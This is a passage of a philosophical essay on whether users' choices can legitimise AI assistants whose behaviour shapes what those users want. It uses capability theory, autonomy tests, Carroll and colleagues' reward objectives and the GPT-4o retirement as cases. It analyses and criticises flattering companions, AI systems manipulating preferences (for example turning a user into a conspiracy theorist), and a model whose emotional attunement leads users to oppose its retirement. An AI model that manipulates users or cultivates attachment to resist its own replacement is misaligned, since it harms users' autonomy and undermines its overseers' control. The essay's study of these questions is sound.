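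London and Heidari hold that a system provides a weak benefit if it merely lets someone do something new and agreeable, such as play music on a voice-controlled speaker without having to find her phone. They consider a benefit meaningful if it improves her access to basic capabilities, such as health or the company of others, or helps her carry out her life plans. The philosophers Danaher and Sætra hold that any added option increases a person's freedom, but London and Heidari think some options are too trivial to count. An assistant that lets a poor shopkeeper build a website she could never afford to have made may do more for her plans than the speaker does for most of its owners.

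London and Heidari also set two minimum conditions for a permissible interaction. First, the interaction must leave the person at least one way of living that is above a basic threshold on every central capability. Second, for each of the lives previously open to her that were best by her own considered values, it must leave her at least one life that is as good. They score a life separately for each of her goals, so one life is as good as another only if it does at least as well on every goal.

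Suppose Joel has two goals, a career and being able to speak up for himself, and he could lead either of two lives. The scores out of 10 are invented.

| Joel's life | Career | Speaking up for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Writes his own essays | 6 | 8 |
| Leaves his essays to the assistant | 8 | 3 |

Neither life is better on both goals, so both are among his best. If he leaves his essays to the assistant until he can no longer write them, only the second life remains. It scores 3 on a goal where the first life scored 8, so the second condition fails. His five-star rating and monthly renewals don't change this result, and here London and Heidari's account differs most clearly from consumer sovereignty.

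The condition may be too strict. It implies that no gain in Joel's career could make up for even a small loss in his ability to speak for himself, yet people often knowingly trade one goal for another. Satellite navigation would fail the same test for a driver who counts finding her own way among her goals, even if she would happily give that up for the places it lets her reach. London and Heidari keep the scores separate partly because some philosophers think it wrong to treat every part of a life as tradable. That is a good reason to protect a few things from being traded, but a weaker reason to protect everything a person values.

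Their model also describes a single moment. They mention that practice builds skills over time, but they treat a person's characteristics and values as fixed during the interaction and leave changes in values to later work. Applying the model to a skill that fades over two years therefore goes beyond what they claim for it.

Li's more recent review of alignment research covers proposals to record the reasons behind a preference as well as the preference itself, which would help with a different part of the problem. Li warns that without the reasons, developers may adopt norms that came from manipulation, addiction or imbalances of power. If a company knew that Hana renewed because the assistant saved her time and Joel because he could no longer manage alone, it would better understand what the assistant was doing for each of them.

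### Who decides which capabilities count?

Sen spoke of the lives people "have reason to value". Crooked Timber's *[CA 02] The helicopter view* (2014) asks who these people are, and whether each person decides alone or everyone decides together. Nussbaum answers with a list of ten central capabilities. She thinks governments owe everyone a threshold level of each. Several bear on AI assistants, including practical reason, which is the ability to form a conception of a good life and reflect critically on it, and affiliation, which includes the ability to live with and show concern for others. With this list, a regulator could say fairly definitely why Joel's inability to argue matters more than a driver's poor sense of direction. Critics complain that the list reflects the outlook of an American liberal, and find it suspicious that it barely changed after years of discussion with people in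 other cultures. Nussbaum replies that the list is a proposal for democratic debate.

Sen refused to draw up a fixed list of capabilities because he thought the people concerned should settle the matter by public reasoning and democratic procedures. They need not agree on everything. Suppose four people think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four still prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one unit of health and two of literacy. Citizens might similarly disagree about how much unaided writing matters and still agree that children should learn it.

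Sen's answer makes it hard to judge assistants by capability now, because few societies have held the debate it calls for. Until they do, a company that appeals to capability will have to choose the capabilities itself, and users can question its right to do so, just as they can question its right to choose the assistant's other values.

In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire, Whatever We Might Desire* (2006), Sugden objects to the phrase "reason to value". He argues that if opportunities count only when people have reason to want what they offer, somebody has to judge those reasons, and that judgement may override what people actually want. He prefers to value opportunity for whatever a person might turn out to desire. On his view, Joel's liking for finished essays needs no approval from philosophers or voters.

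The usual reply is that Sen and Nussbaum want to secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Nussbaum would guarantee everyone enough food and still respect the ascetic who fasts. This reply works better for voting or eating than for skills, because a citizen who skips one election can still vote at the next, while people keep skills by using them. If Joel never writes, he will lose the ability to write, so anyone who wants to protect that capability has to get him to write now and then. The reply depends on a distinction between offering him an option and making him take it, which is then hard to maintain.

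London and Heidari's treatment of paternalism suggests a limit. In a case they adapt, a man deep in conversation on a subway platform steps onto a downtown train, although his friend knows he means to go uptown. The friend may pull him off because she knows what he would choose if he were paying attention, he is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the tug does him little harm. A regulator who wanted to ration Joel's assistant would have time to tell him what he was missing. She could have him write one essay unaided and show him the result. If he then carried on as before, Sugden's objection to overruling him would be very strong, at least if Joel is an adult and nobody else suffers.

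### Measuring what people do not do

A company can count the essays Joel writes with its assistant, but its logs don't include the essays he could write without it, which are also part of his capability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general complaint that the capability approach requires more information than anyone could collect, and that inquiring closely into what people are really able to do may be invasive. An assistant that constantly tested what its users could do alone would annoy most of them and give its maker a record of their weaknesses.

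Sen answered that a crude measure of the right thing can be more useful than a precise measure of the wrong thing. The Human Development Index, which he devised with the economist Mahbub ul Haq, combines only income, schooling and length of life. Yet such figures showed that life expectancy in 2010 was 72 in the Philippines and 52 in South Africa, although income per person was more than twice as high in South Africa. Similarly, two assistants with identical ratings might differ as much in what their users can do after a year.

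Unaided skill is one of the easier capabilities to measure, because researchers can take the assistant away for an hour and set a test, as Bastani and colleagues did. But the test shows only what someone can do in an hour when a researcher asks her to, not whether she would ever have time to do it in her job. Other capabilities are much harder to observe. Nobody can test whether the widower could still make a friend, and if he has stopped going out, a year without invitations may be due to him, his neighbours or the chatbot.

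## When a changed preference is still the user's own

If Joel comes to prefer leaving his essays to an assistant, his preference has a cause, but so does the preference of a student who comes to love writing essays. People acquire nearly all their wants from parents, schools, friends and products, so critics of user choice can't object to a preference just because something influenced it. They need a test that rules out some kinds of influence but not education.

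Four cases will help in judging such tests:

- A teacher reads novels aloud to a class of bored fourteen-year-olds, and one girl leaves school loving them.
- An accountant asks a coding assistant for a script to tidy her spreadsheets. It explains each line, and a year later she programs for pleasure at weekends.
- A man talks every night to an AI companion that praises whatever he does. After some months he wants more of the praise and less of his friends' company.
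- A woman asks an assistant for lamb recipes. It supplies them, but over several conversations it also describes how farms treat lambs, and she gives up meat.

Most people would approve of the teacher and the coding assistant and worry about the companion. They would disagree about the meat, largely because they disagree about whether eating it is wrong. A good test should let us judge whether the woman's new preference is her own without first settling that question.

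The table applies five tests. A change passes if, by that standard, the new preference belongs to the person who has it.

| Test | Novels | Programming | Flattery | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The want arose independently of the influencer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The influence was open | Disputed | Passes | Passes if the maker discloses it | Disputed |
| The person endorses the change on reflection | Passes | Passes | Passes if the influence went deep enough | Passes |
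| The earlier self would have accepted it | Fails | Probably passes | Disputed | Fails |
| The influencer does not profit from it | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

### Independence and openness

Everyone fails the independence test, including the girl who loves novels. Hayek used literature to show that a learned want can be worth satisfying, and the same example shows that it can also be one's own. A milder test would compare each person with who she would have become anyway. Perhaps a librarian would have led the girl to love novels two years later. But it would be odd if that possibility made her love of Jane Austen more truly hers, since she never met the librarian.

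Openness is more promising, since deceiving someone is an obvious way to take a decision away from them. But teachers are not always open, and this one may have picked a murder mystery to hook the class and never told them why. If the girl found out at thirty, she would probably love novels just as much, so her taste has no covert explanation in Colburn's sense.

The companion's maker could easily be open with users. Suppose the first screen says that the companion will always praise the user and that many users come to rely on it. The man reads this, agrees and comes to rely on it too. He has not been deceived, but hearing something pleasant every night still affects him, just as a gambler may know the odds and keep playing.

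In the meat case, much depends on what the woman asked. If she asked whether eating lamb is wrong, she knew she was hearing an argument. If she asked only for recipes, and the maker had trained the assistant to convert people, she didn't know anyone was trying to persuade her, even if every sentence about farming was true.

### Endorsement that the influence produced

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of endorsement. People have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, and when he does, Frankfurt thinks he acts against his will. Another addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. They differ in their second-order volitions, Frankfurt's term for desires about which desire should lead them to act.

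This explains why the accountant's new hobby seems her own, since she likes being someone who programs. It also distinguishes two possible users of the companion. One deletes the app every Sunday, ashamed of needing it, and reinstalls it on Monday. The other is glad that he has learned to enjoy praise.

But his gladness may have the same source as his craving. If the companion has told him every night that healthy people accept praise and only damaged people look for criticism, it has shaped his attitude to the desire as well as the desire itself. Frankfurt later wrote that how a person came to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether he acts on it freely.

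Frankfurt's view has the awkward consequence that manipulation can pass his test by being more thorough. If an influence changes only what someone wants, it leaves them in conflict with themselves and the change fails the test. If it also changes what they want to want, the change passes. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This change would pass easily because Bob, once influenced, wants the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later stops believing them.

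John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, tried to solve this problem by asking about the process as well as the result. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she meets three conditions:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
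3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The accountant meets all three conditions. The woman who gave up meat meets the first only if she would have kept using the app after learning what the remarks about farming were for. For the companion's user, the second condition matters most. If months of agreement have left him unable to bear an unflattering thought about himself, his approval of the process does little to show that his changed preference is his own.

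The girl is a harder case because she groaned through the first two novels and might well have resisted if she had realised what her teacher was doing. In later work, Christman asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected now on how she acquired it. The girl passes this test because she looks back on the lessons with gratitude.

The revision also brings back some of Frankfurt's difficulty, because the present self is judging again. A man who grew up in a sect may examine his upbringing carefully and approve of it by standards the sect taught him. Christman can reply that the sect damaged the man's capacity for reflection. But to make that reply fairly, Christman needs an account of healthy reflection that doesn't assume it would lead the man to leave.

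### The earlier self and the influencer's profit

Consulting the user's earlier self avoids relying on a self that the influence has already changed, but the earlier self can also reject changes that seem legitimate. The man who signed up for a companion might have been appalled to hear that he would soon prefer it to his friends. But the girl at fourteen would have rejected the novels, and the woman who asked for lamb recipes might have said that no argument could make her give up meat. If her earlier self has the final say, she can't be persuaded by an argument she hadn't yet heard when she formed that opinion.

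The same rule would block moral progress. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a society's change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks arbitrary if we consider only preferences. Many slaveholders would have refused that change in advance, but their refusal would not show whether their later views were their own.

The test also doesn't specify which earlier self to consult. Suppose the companion becomes slightly more flattering each week and asks the man's permission each time. He accepts every change, although when he signed up he would have rejected the fiftieth version. That version passes the test if we consult his self from the week before, but fails if we consult the self who signed up.

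The profit test would rule out most commercial flattery, but also the coding assistant, because its maker earns more when accountants take up programming. A private piano teacher also profits from a pupil's love of the piano. And a charity could run the flattering companion at a loss with the same effect on the man. Profit is therefore weak evidence about whose preference it is. It is more useful as a warning, since a company that gains from a change has a reason to bring it about and less reason to check whether it is good for anyone.

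Combining tests helps somewhat. Nobody here could pass all five, but requiring both openness and Christman's conditions gives fairly sensible results. The accountant passes, and so does the girl if we allow teachers some discretion, while secret persuasion about meat fails. The combination also makes us ask whether the companion's user can still reflect. But it would accept the preference of a man who is fully informed, has intact judgement and prefers flattery to his friends. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong has to argue that flattery is worse for him than friendship, because the combined test already counts the preference as his own.

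### Eight choices among a person's selves

Developers face the same problem when they decide what to train a system to achieve. Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences an AI system can change. In this model, developers must choose which version of her preferences to use when scoring each step. The researchers compare eight objectives, each of which makes this choice differently.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
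|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self, for the step it lives through | Rewards changing a person into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last self | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The first self | Can keep a person as she was |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and can still cause harm |
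| Constrained real-time reward | Each self, as long as the system doesn't alter how she develops | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Misses harm that appears later |
| Privileged reward | One self that developers regard as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Often allows nothing but inaction |

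Several of these resemble the tests above. Initial reward gives authority to the earlier self, and final reward relies on endorsement after the event. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward are forms of the independence test, since both depend on how the person would have developed without the system.

The objectives have no counterpart to openness or profit. They score what happens from the standpoint of one self or another, without recording whether the system informed the person or deceived her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a self in their model can score the system's actions but cannot directly express a view about being changed into a different self. Christman's conditions concern the person's view of that change.

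Natural shifts reward lets people change but gives the system no credit for changing them. It fails for Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. If the system left him alone, he would go on dreaming, so the objective scores every outcome by his dream, and the policy that scores best is to push him into poetry. The girl's lessons, too, are scored by the standards she would have had without them.

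Constrained real-time reward prevents such harm by forbidding the system from changing how the person develops at all. The coding assistant could tidy the accountant's spreadsheets but could not explain the script if doing so might make her keen on programming.

Developers using privileged reward might choose an idealised self. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could observe such a self. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who defended a similar idea, thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Choosing a self also does not protect it, since a system that served Derek's ambition would end up destroying that ambition.

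ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, tries to avoid choosing. A policy π qualifies if every self θ that the person could become expects at least as much from it as from a system that does nothing:

expected score of π, judged by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing, judged by θ, for every θ

Among the qualifying policies, developers pick one that they cannot improve for any self without making another self worse off. Doing nothing always qualifies and is often the only policy that does. Over three steps, Bob's natural self gives inaction 30 points. Showing him one conspiracy theory would bring the total to −80, with a loss of 100 points at that step and a gain of 20 from the other two, so his natural self vetoes it. Diana has the same scores as Bob, but her AI trainer could nudge her off the couch. Her tired self therefore vetoes every nudge, although her energetic self would be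 grateful.

Even if all of a person's selves agree on a change, the method used to bring it about may still be unacceptable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. ParetoUD allows the system to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every version of him in the model rates this at least as highly as doing nothing, but the researchers find the result hard to assess.

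The researchers roughly judged the best policies under each objective. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never produced a result they considered undesirable, but mostly because the best policy was to do nothing. Each of the other six objectives produced an undesirable result in at least one example. The researchers chose examples that would expose weaknesses, so their results don't show how often the objectives would fail in practice.

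Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of the best way to do it. Similarly, societies hold acceptable elections even though theorists have proved that no voting rule has every property we might want. An assistant could likewise influence people in ways most of them would find reasonable, even without an ideal objective.

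### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers stop trying to match anyone's preferences and instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its social role. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. Developers would hold a narrow tool to the norms of its task and a general assistant to an ideal of what a good assistant is.

This proposal explains the teacher's case better than any of the five tests. Forming tastes is part of a teacher's job, so she doesn't need the girl's advance permission. A waiter who kept describing lambs to diners would be overstepping his role even if everything he said was true. An assistant that people use for recipes is more like a waiter. The same remarks would be welcome from an assistant that the woman had asked to challenge her opinions. The proposal also explains how a coding assistant can teach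 the accountant without setting out to change her life.

It works far less well for the companion. People have spent a long time working out what teachers and doctors may do to those in their care, and they still argue about it. The purpose of an AI companion is even less settled. Its maker may say its role is to comfort people, and the man may agree, in which case constant praise looks like good service. His friends may say a good companion tells the truth. To choose between these accounts, the negotiators must decide whether it is acceptable to make someone want flattery, which is the question the role was supposed to answer. They may also reach the wrong answer if many of them already use companions and have come to like what companions do.

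Negotiating norms for AI companions could still be worthwhile. Professions adopt codes of conduct before they agree on everything, and the negotiators could include people who have never used a companion. But because the proposal relies on a settled role, it is most useful where people already agree about which influence is acceptable.

### Values with their reasons attached

Edelman and colleagues object that a list of preferences contains no reasons. A person's wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company and finally quarterly revenue for the market. Each step loses information about what she cared about. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick" models of value, which represent what a value concerns, how it relates to other values and why someone holds it. They compare such a model to a grammar, which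 limits how people can build sentences but not what they may say.

If people's reasons are recorded, developers could ask whether a change is an improvement from the person's own point of view. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one. If two values conflict, a third may improve on both by giving the person a way to decide when each should prevail. For example, someone who values respect for the listener can use it to decide when to be honest and when to be tactful. The novelist choosing between a candid assistant and a warm one might find this value more useful than a preference for either.

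The woman who gave up meat may always have cared about cruelty to animals without considering lambs. If so, the assistant helped her notice the omission, and her new preference follows from a value she already held. The companion's user seems unable to explain his change in this way. He once valued friends who knew him well, and months of praise haven't shown him that this was a mistake.

Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues have tested one version of the idea, which Edelman and colleagues describe in detail. A language model interviewed people about moral questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It encouraged them to go beyond slogans and say what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether the girl could talk to someone with more experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving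 from one such value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not rank highest.

That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but people can find a process fair even if it hasn't made them wiser. A language model conducted the interviews and may have influenced the judgements of wisdom that followed. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question. Until someone answers it, their proposal faces the same difficulty as Frankfurt's test, because the influence that changed a preference may also have produced the user's reasons for it. For example, a clever enough companion could teach its user to say that friendship had blinded him to the value of acceptance.

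Other people can at least examine reasons. The man's sister can point out that his new reason is poor, but she has little to dispute if he says only that he prefers the companion. She and the man may still disagree about what counts as an error. Someone who believes that animals have no moral standing will deny that the woman's old values left anything out.

### Limits on the path of change

Kanwal and Tran complain that Full-Stack Alignment describes what coherent values would look like without supplying a way to train a system to respect them. They also find ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. They accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose to regulate how. A system may pursue the user's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, only within these five constraints:

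- Inner coherence: it must not set her passing wants too sharply against her goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: it must not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not be expected to make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
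- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The constraint on factual beliefs is particularly useful in the four cases. If the companion tells the man that his dreadful poems are brilliant, and he wants its company because he believes this, the companion violates the constraint even if he is delighted. The woman's assistant complies as long as it describes farming accurately and doesn't exaggerate. Nobody has to decide whether eating meat is wrong, because Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint to factual errors and not to moral disagreements. However, the constraint doesn't address a companion that is warm and attentive and never says anything false.

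Reflective endorsement is much weaker protection. Kanwal and Tran judge it from the preferences a person has at the end, so a system that has thoroughly changed her can satisfy it in the same way that influenced Bob satisfies Frankfurt. They rely on the other constraints to prevent this, and bounded influence is the natural candidate. It compares the person with a baseline, a version of her who had different treatment. If Δₜ is the distance between the two versions' expected preferences at time t, the constraint is

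Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, with no single Δₜ greater than δ

B limits the total influence and δ limits the gap at any one time. Suppose B is 100 points and δ is 50, and we measure the gap once a month. A lesson that permanently raises the girl's liking for novels by 10 points uses 10 points of B every month, so it exceeds B in the eleventh month. Manipulation that shifts someone's preferences by 40 points for one month and then wears off uses only 40, so it stays within both limits. Because the formula adds the gap again each month, it penalises a lasting education more heavily than brief manipulation.

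Developers could avoid this result by choosing a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that they might compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. If a tutor would also have taught the girl to love novels, the distance is close to zero and the lessons are allowed. But then someone has already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable, and the formula only measures how closely the system imitates it. A developer who took a human flatterer as the baseline could show that the companion had hardly influenced the man.

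The proposal's most serious weakness is that its constraints don't specify how to choose the baseline, the limits or the measure of distance, and those choices determine which influences are allowed. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the choices involve value judgements and that their five constraints are not the only reasonable ones. They also concede that what would have happened without the system is a poor baseline when that path was already harmful, as in addiction. If the companion's user was drifting away from his friends before he downloaded the app, a system that kept him close to his baseline would let him keep drifting.

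## Whether choice can confer legitimacy when wants are shaped

Suppose the companion's user keeps paying for it, and nobody can tell whether he is drifting into isolation or learning to accept kindness. His payments might still be evidence that the companion is good for him, or they might give its maker the authority to flatter him whether or not that is good for him. A choice can provide evidence without giving authority, or the reverse. A toddler who keeps reaching for the spinach gives good evidence that he likes it, but he doesn't authorise anything. When an adult refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her doctor may not give her one, even if the doctor is certain it would save her life.

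### Evidence and authority

Shaped wants clearly weaken choice as evidence. Suppose an assistant is as likely to be bad for a user as good for her. Suppose also that 90% of users renew an assistant that is good for them and 30% renew one that is bad for them. Her renewal then raises the probability that hers is good for her from 50% to 75%:

P(good, given that she renews) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

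Now suppose that bad assistants also make people fond of them, so that 80% of their users renew too. Her renewal then raises the probability only to about 53%, even though she wants to renew just as much. The result would be the same if people kept bad assistants because they had given up on anything better, or because leaving was too much trouble.

Whether shaped wants also weaken authority depends on what makes power legitimate. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it. Users' choices then matter mainly as evidence that they do, and anything that weakens this evidence weakens the case for legitimacy. Hutt justified the consumer's power by appeal to liberty, so for him the origin of a want made no difference. If legitimacy is public recognition, as Abiri holds, shaping people's wants might increase it, because people can sincerely recognise an authority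 that taught them to do so.

If legitimacy rests on consent, it matters who shaped the want and how. A contract usually binds a man who signs because a charming salesman made him want a boat, but it does not bind a man who signs after the other party has drugged his drink. The companion's user falls somewhere between them, because he was not deceived, but the companion helped produce his consent to renew.

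### Sugden's opportunity criterion

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that people have coherent preferences. In his view, consumers keep their authority even when their wants have been shaped. People often reverse their choices when the same options are described differently, which is a difficulty for economists who judge markets by how well they satisfy preferences. Sugden instead judges markets by the opportunity they give people. He holds that a person's interest lies in being able, whenever she has a choice to make, to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on at that time.

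Suppose the novelist would pay £20 a month for the warm assistant in January and £20 for the candid one in March, for no reason she can give, and each costs £12 to supply. If companies compete, she can have either one whenever she wants for about £12, because a company that charged £20 would lose her to a rival. Nobody has to know which preference is real. Sugden derives a general result of this kind for an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational.

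In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden explains why he still calls this sovereignty. A sovereign says what she wants and her subjects obey, without an ethical observer first deciding how much weight her preferences deserve. Sugden also thinks a person can regard later decisions as hers to make, and her future preferences as her own, even if she cannot predict those preferences and would not choose them now.

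Galbraith's objection therefore barely weakens the criterion. If a month with the warm assistant makes the novelist want more warmth, she has as much opportunity as before, as long as she can still get candour when she wants it.

The seller's influence over what she notices is a bigger problem. Suppose the candid setting is four menus deep, and when she asks the assistant whether another product would edit her novel better, it never mentions the best one. Sugden could say that she had the opportunity and didn't use it, but his case for markets relies on rivals finding customers who would pay them, and a rival can't win a customer who never hears of it. For opportunity to mean anything to her, it has to include a reasonable chance of discovering her options.

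Obstacles to leaving reduce opportunity directly. Suppose a candid rival would be worth £5 a month more to the novelist, but she would have to spend £60 worth of time teaching it about her characters. She gains from switching only if she stays with the rival for more than a year. Sugden could hardly excuse such an obstacle by saying that she chose her present assistant freely, because in his formal analysis the opportunity to restrict one's own future opportunities has no value. A company can therefore appeal to his criterion if it has changed what its customers want, but not if it keeps them by making it hard to leave.

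Sugden allows an exception for people who want someone else to restrain them, for example from using harmful and addictive products. Markets serve these people badly, because a man who pays for an app that locks his AI companion at midnight can pay for another that unlocks it an hour later. Sugden thinks such cases are rare, and they may be across the whole economy. They could be much more common among users of AI companions, since nearly a quarter of participants in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' month-long trial came to want the model more while liking it less. However, the researchers did not ask these participants whether they would have welcomed a lock.

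### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a model that some customers loved, provides a test of these ideas. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* reported that a petition against the decision had more than 20,000 signatures. Software developers can still use a version from November 2024, but Wu's (2026) *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that OpenAI withdrew the later version from them on 17 February.

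OpenAI appealed to users' choices both when it brought GPT-4o back and when it retired it. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It retired the model partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

But users made those choices from a menu that OpenAI had arranged. Newer models were the default, and only paying subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether its figure included people who couldn't select the model. If it did, and if one user in twenty paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o were choosing it each day. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT also confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation,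 whichever model the user had picked.

There is a good case for taking the campaigners' demand seriously. Many had used both models, so they knew more about the alternatives than most customers do, and some still wanted GPT-4o six months after OpenAI restored it. Wu used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. These figures are provisional, since Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on only 200 posts. But they suggest that the campaign was about more than attachment. Other people can test a claim that GPT-5 is worse at creative work, for example.

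Some users objected mainly to having no say. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected posts from 381 account holders during the first protests. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found rights language in 28% of posts that described a loss of choice and 15% of other posts. Grief language was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. People who think in terms of rights probably also write more about choice, so this does not show that losing the choice caused the protest. But the users who objected to having no say were making a claim about authority, and OpenAI could not have answered it by proving that GPT-5 was better for them.

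The main argument against deferring to the campaign is that GPT-4o may have created the demand for its own survival. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. This is a good reason not to treat the campaign as proof that GPT-4o benefited people, but it doesn't justify dismissing everything the campaigners said. If every protest were taken only as evidence that the model had captured its users, no protest could count in any model's favour. Zuckerberg made the opposite mistake by treating every popular use as proof of value.

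A different objection applies even if the users' wants were entirely their own. Consent gives permission, so if users' choices authorised GPT-4o's manner, OpenAI could rightfully keep offering it, but their choices did not thereby oblige it to. Similarly, a diner who loves a restaurant's lamb stew makes it acceptable to serve him the stew, but he cannot oblige the chef to cook it for ever. Sugden's consumer cannot oblige producers either, because they supply what she wants only if she will pay what it costs.

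The campaigners may have had a better claim of another kind. In their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), they accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about the model's future and failing to give "plenty of notice". If OpenAI made such promises, it owed users what it had promised, whatever had caused their attachment to the model. By Wu's count, users also called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them in 46% of the posts that made a definite demand, and for access to the model in 42%. For AI systems in general, Abiri similarly recommends published rules, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and an impartial review of contested decisions. A company could provide all of this without letting its customers decide which models it keeps.

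Few campaigners wrote about moving to another assistant. Lai thinks this was because many had come to identify their companion with GPT-4o itself. One user wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described others who tried to recreate the model. The exit argument is weak for someone attached to one model, however many rivals there are.

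### When an assistant's norms coerce

Lai calls the forced switch to GPT-5 coercive. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, offer a test that suggests otherwise. They imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because of the norms its makers gave it. If she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, nobody has coerced her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, or can avoid it only with great difficulty, its makers may be coercing her through it.

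On this test, OpenAI did not coerce the campaigners by retiring a model, since they could still use any other. A historian who could consult an archive only through one assistant would have a stronger complaint, even if she had no feelings about the assistant. The novelist who would have to rebuild £60 worth of notes falls between the two, and her complaint is stronger the more it would cost her to leave.

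Steingrüber and Baum point out that if several assistants with different norms are available for every purpose, experts can write those norms without coercing anyone. This supports defenders of choice, but the absence of coercion does not settle whether an assistant's values are legitimate. The companion app's user is not coerced, since he can delete the app whenever he likes, but it is still unclear how far his wish to keep using it makes its values legitimate.

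### Voters and people who never chose

Critics of user choice often want voters or regulators to set limits on assistants. A defender can reply that parties, newspapers and perhaps assistants shape what voters want too, so if shaped wants cannot give authority to a company, they cannot give it to a government. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the dependence effect alone justifies political control. Voters may even have less reason than customers to choose carefully, because one vote almost never changes a result, whereas the novelist gets the assistant she picks.

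Steingrüber and Baum stress that democratic procedures also need a justification. Any vote presupposes norms, such as the equality of voters, that some of the people affected may reject. People who disagree deeply may agree only on norms too minimal to restrain anything.

Some defenders of voting appeal to a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the right option out of two, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all take their opinion from one assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time too. In the same way, a million customers renewing their subscriptions don't provide a million independent judgements if the product has influenced them all.

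The case for some political control is stronger when it rests on the effects on people who never chose the assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel, which partly harms the other person in the quarrel, who had not agreed to anything. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list wider risks of fitting assistants to individual users, including polarisation, lost jobs and environmental damage, and note that effects on individuals become effects on society as they accumulate. For example, if assistants misinform millions of users by confirming their low opinion of immigrants, immigrants who use no assistant have to live with the resulting policies.

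Voters can act on such effects without deciding whether anybody's preferences are defective. But this doesn't give them a reason to regulate everything. For example, how warmly an assistant praises a novel affects hardly anyone except the novelist and the publishers who receive the novel.

### Making choices more informative

A company or regulator could also leave the decision to users and try to learn more from it. In the calculation about renewals, a renewal was weak evidence because 80% of users kept an assistant that was bad for them. Delayed ratings, periods without the assistant, portable memory and a separation between advice and advertising might lower that figure.

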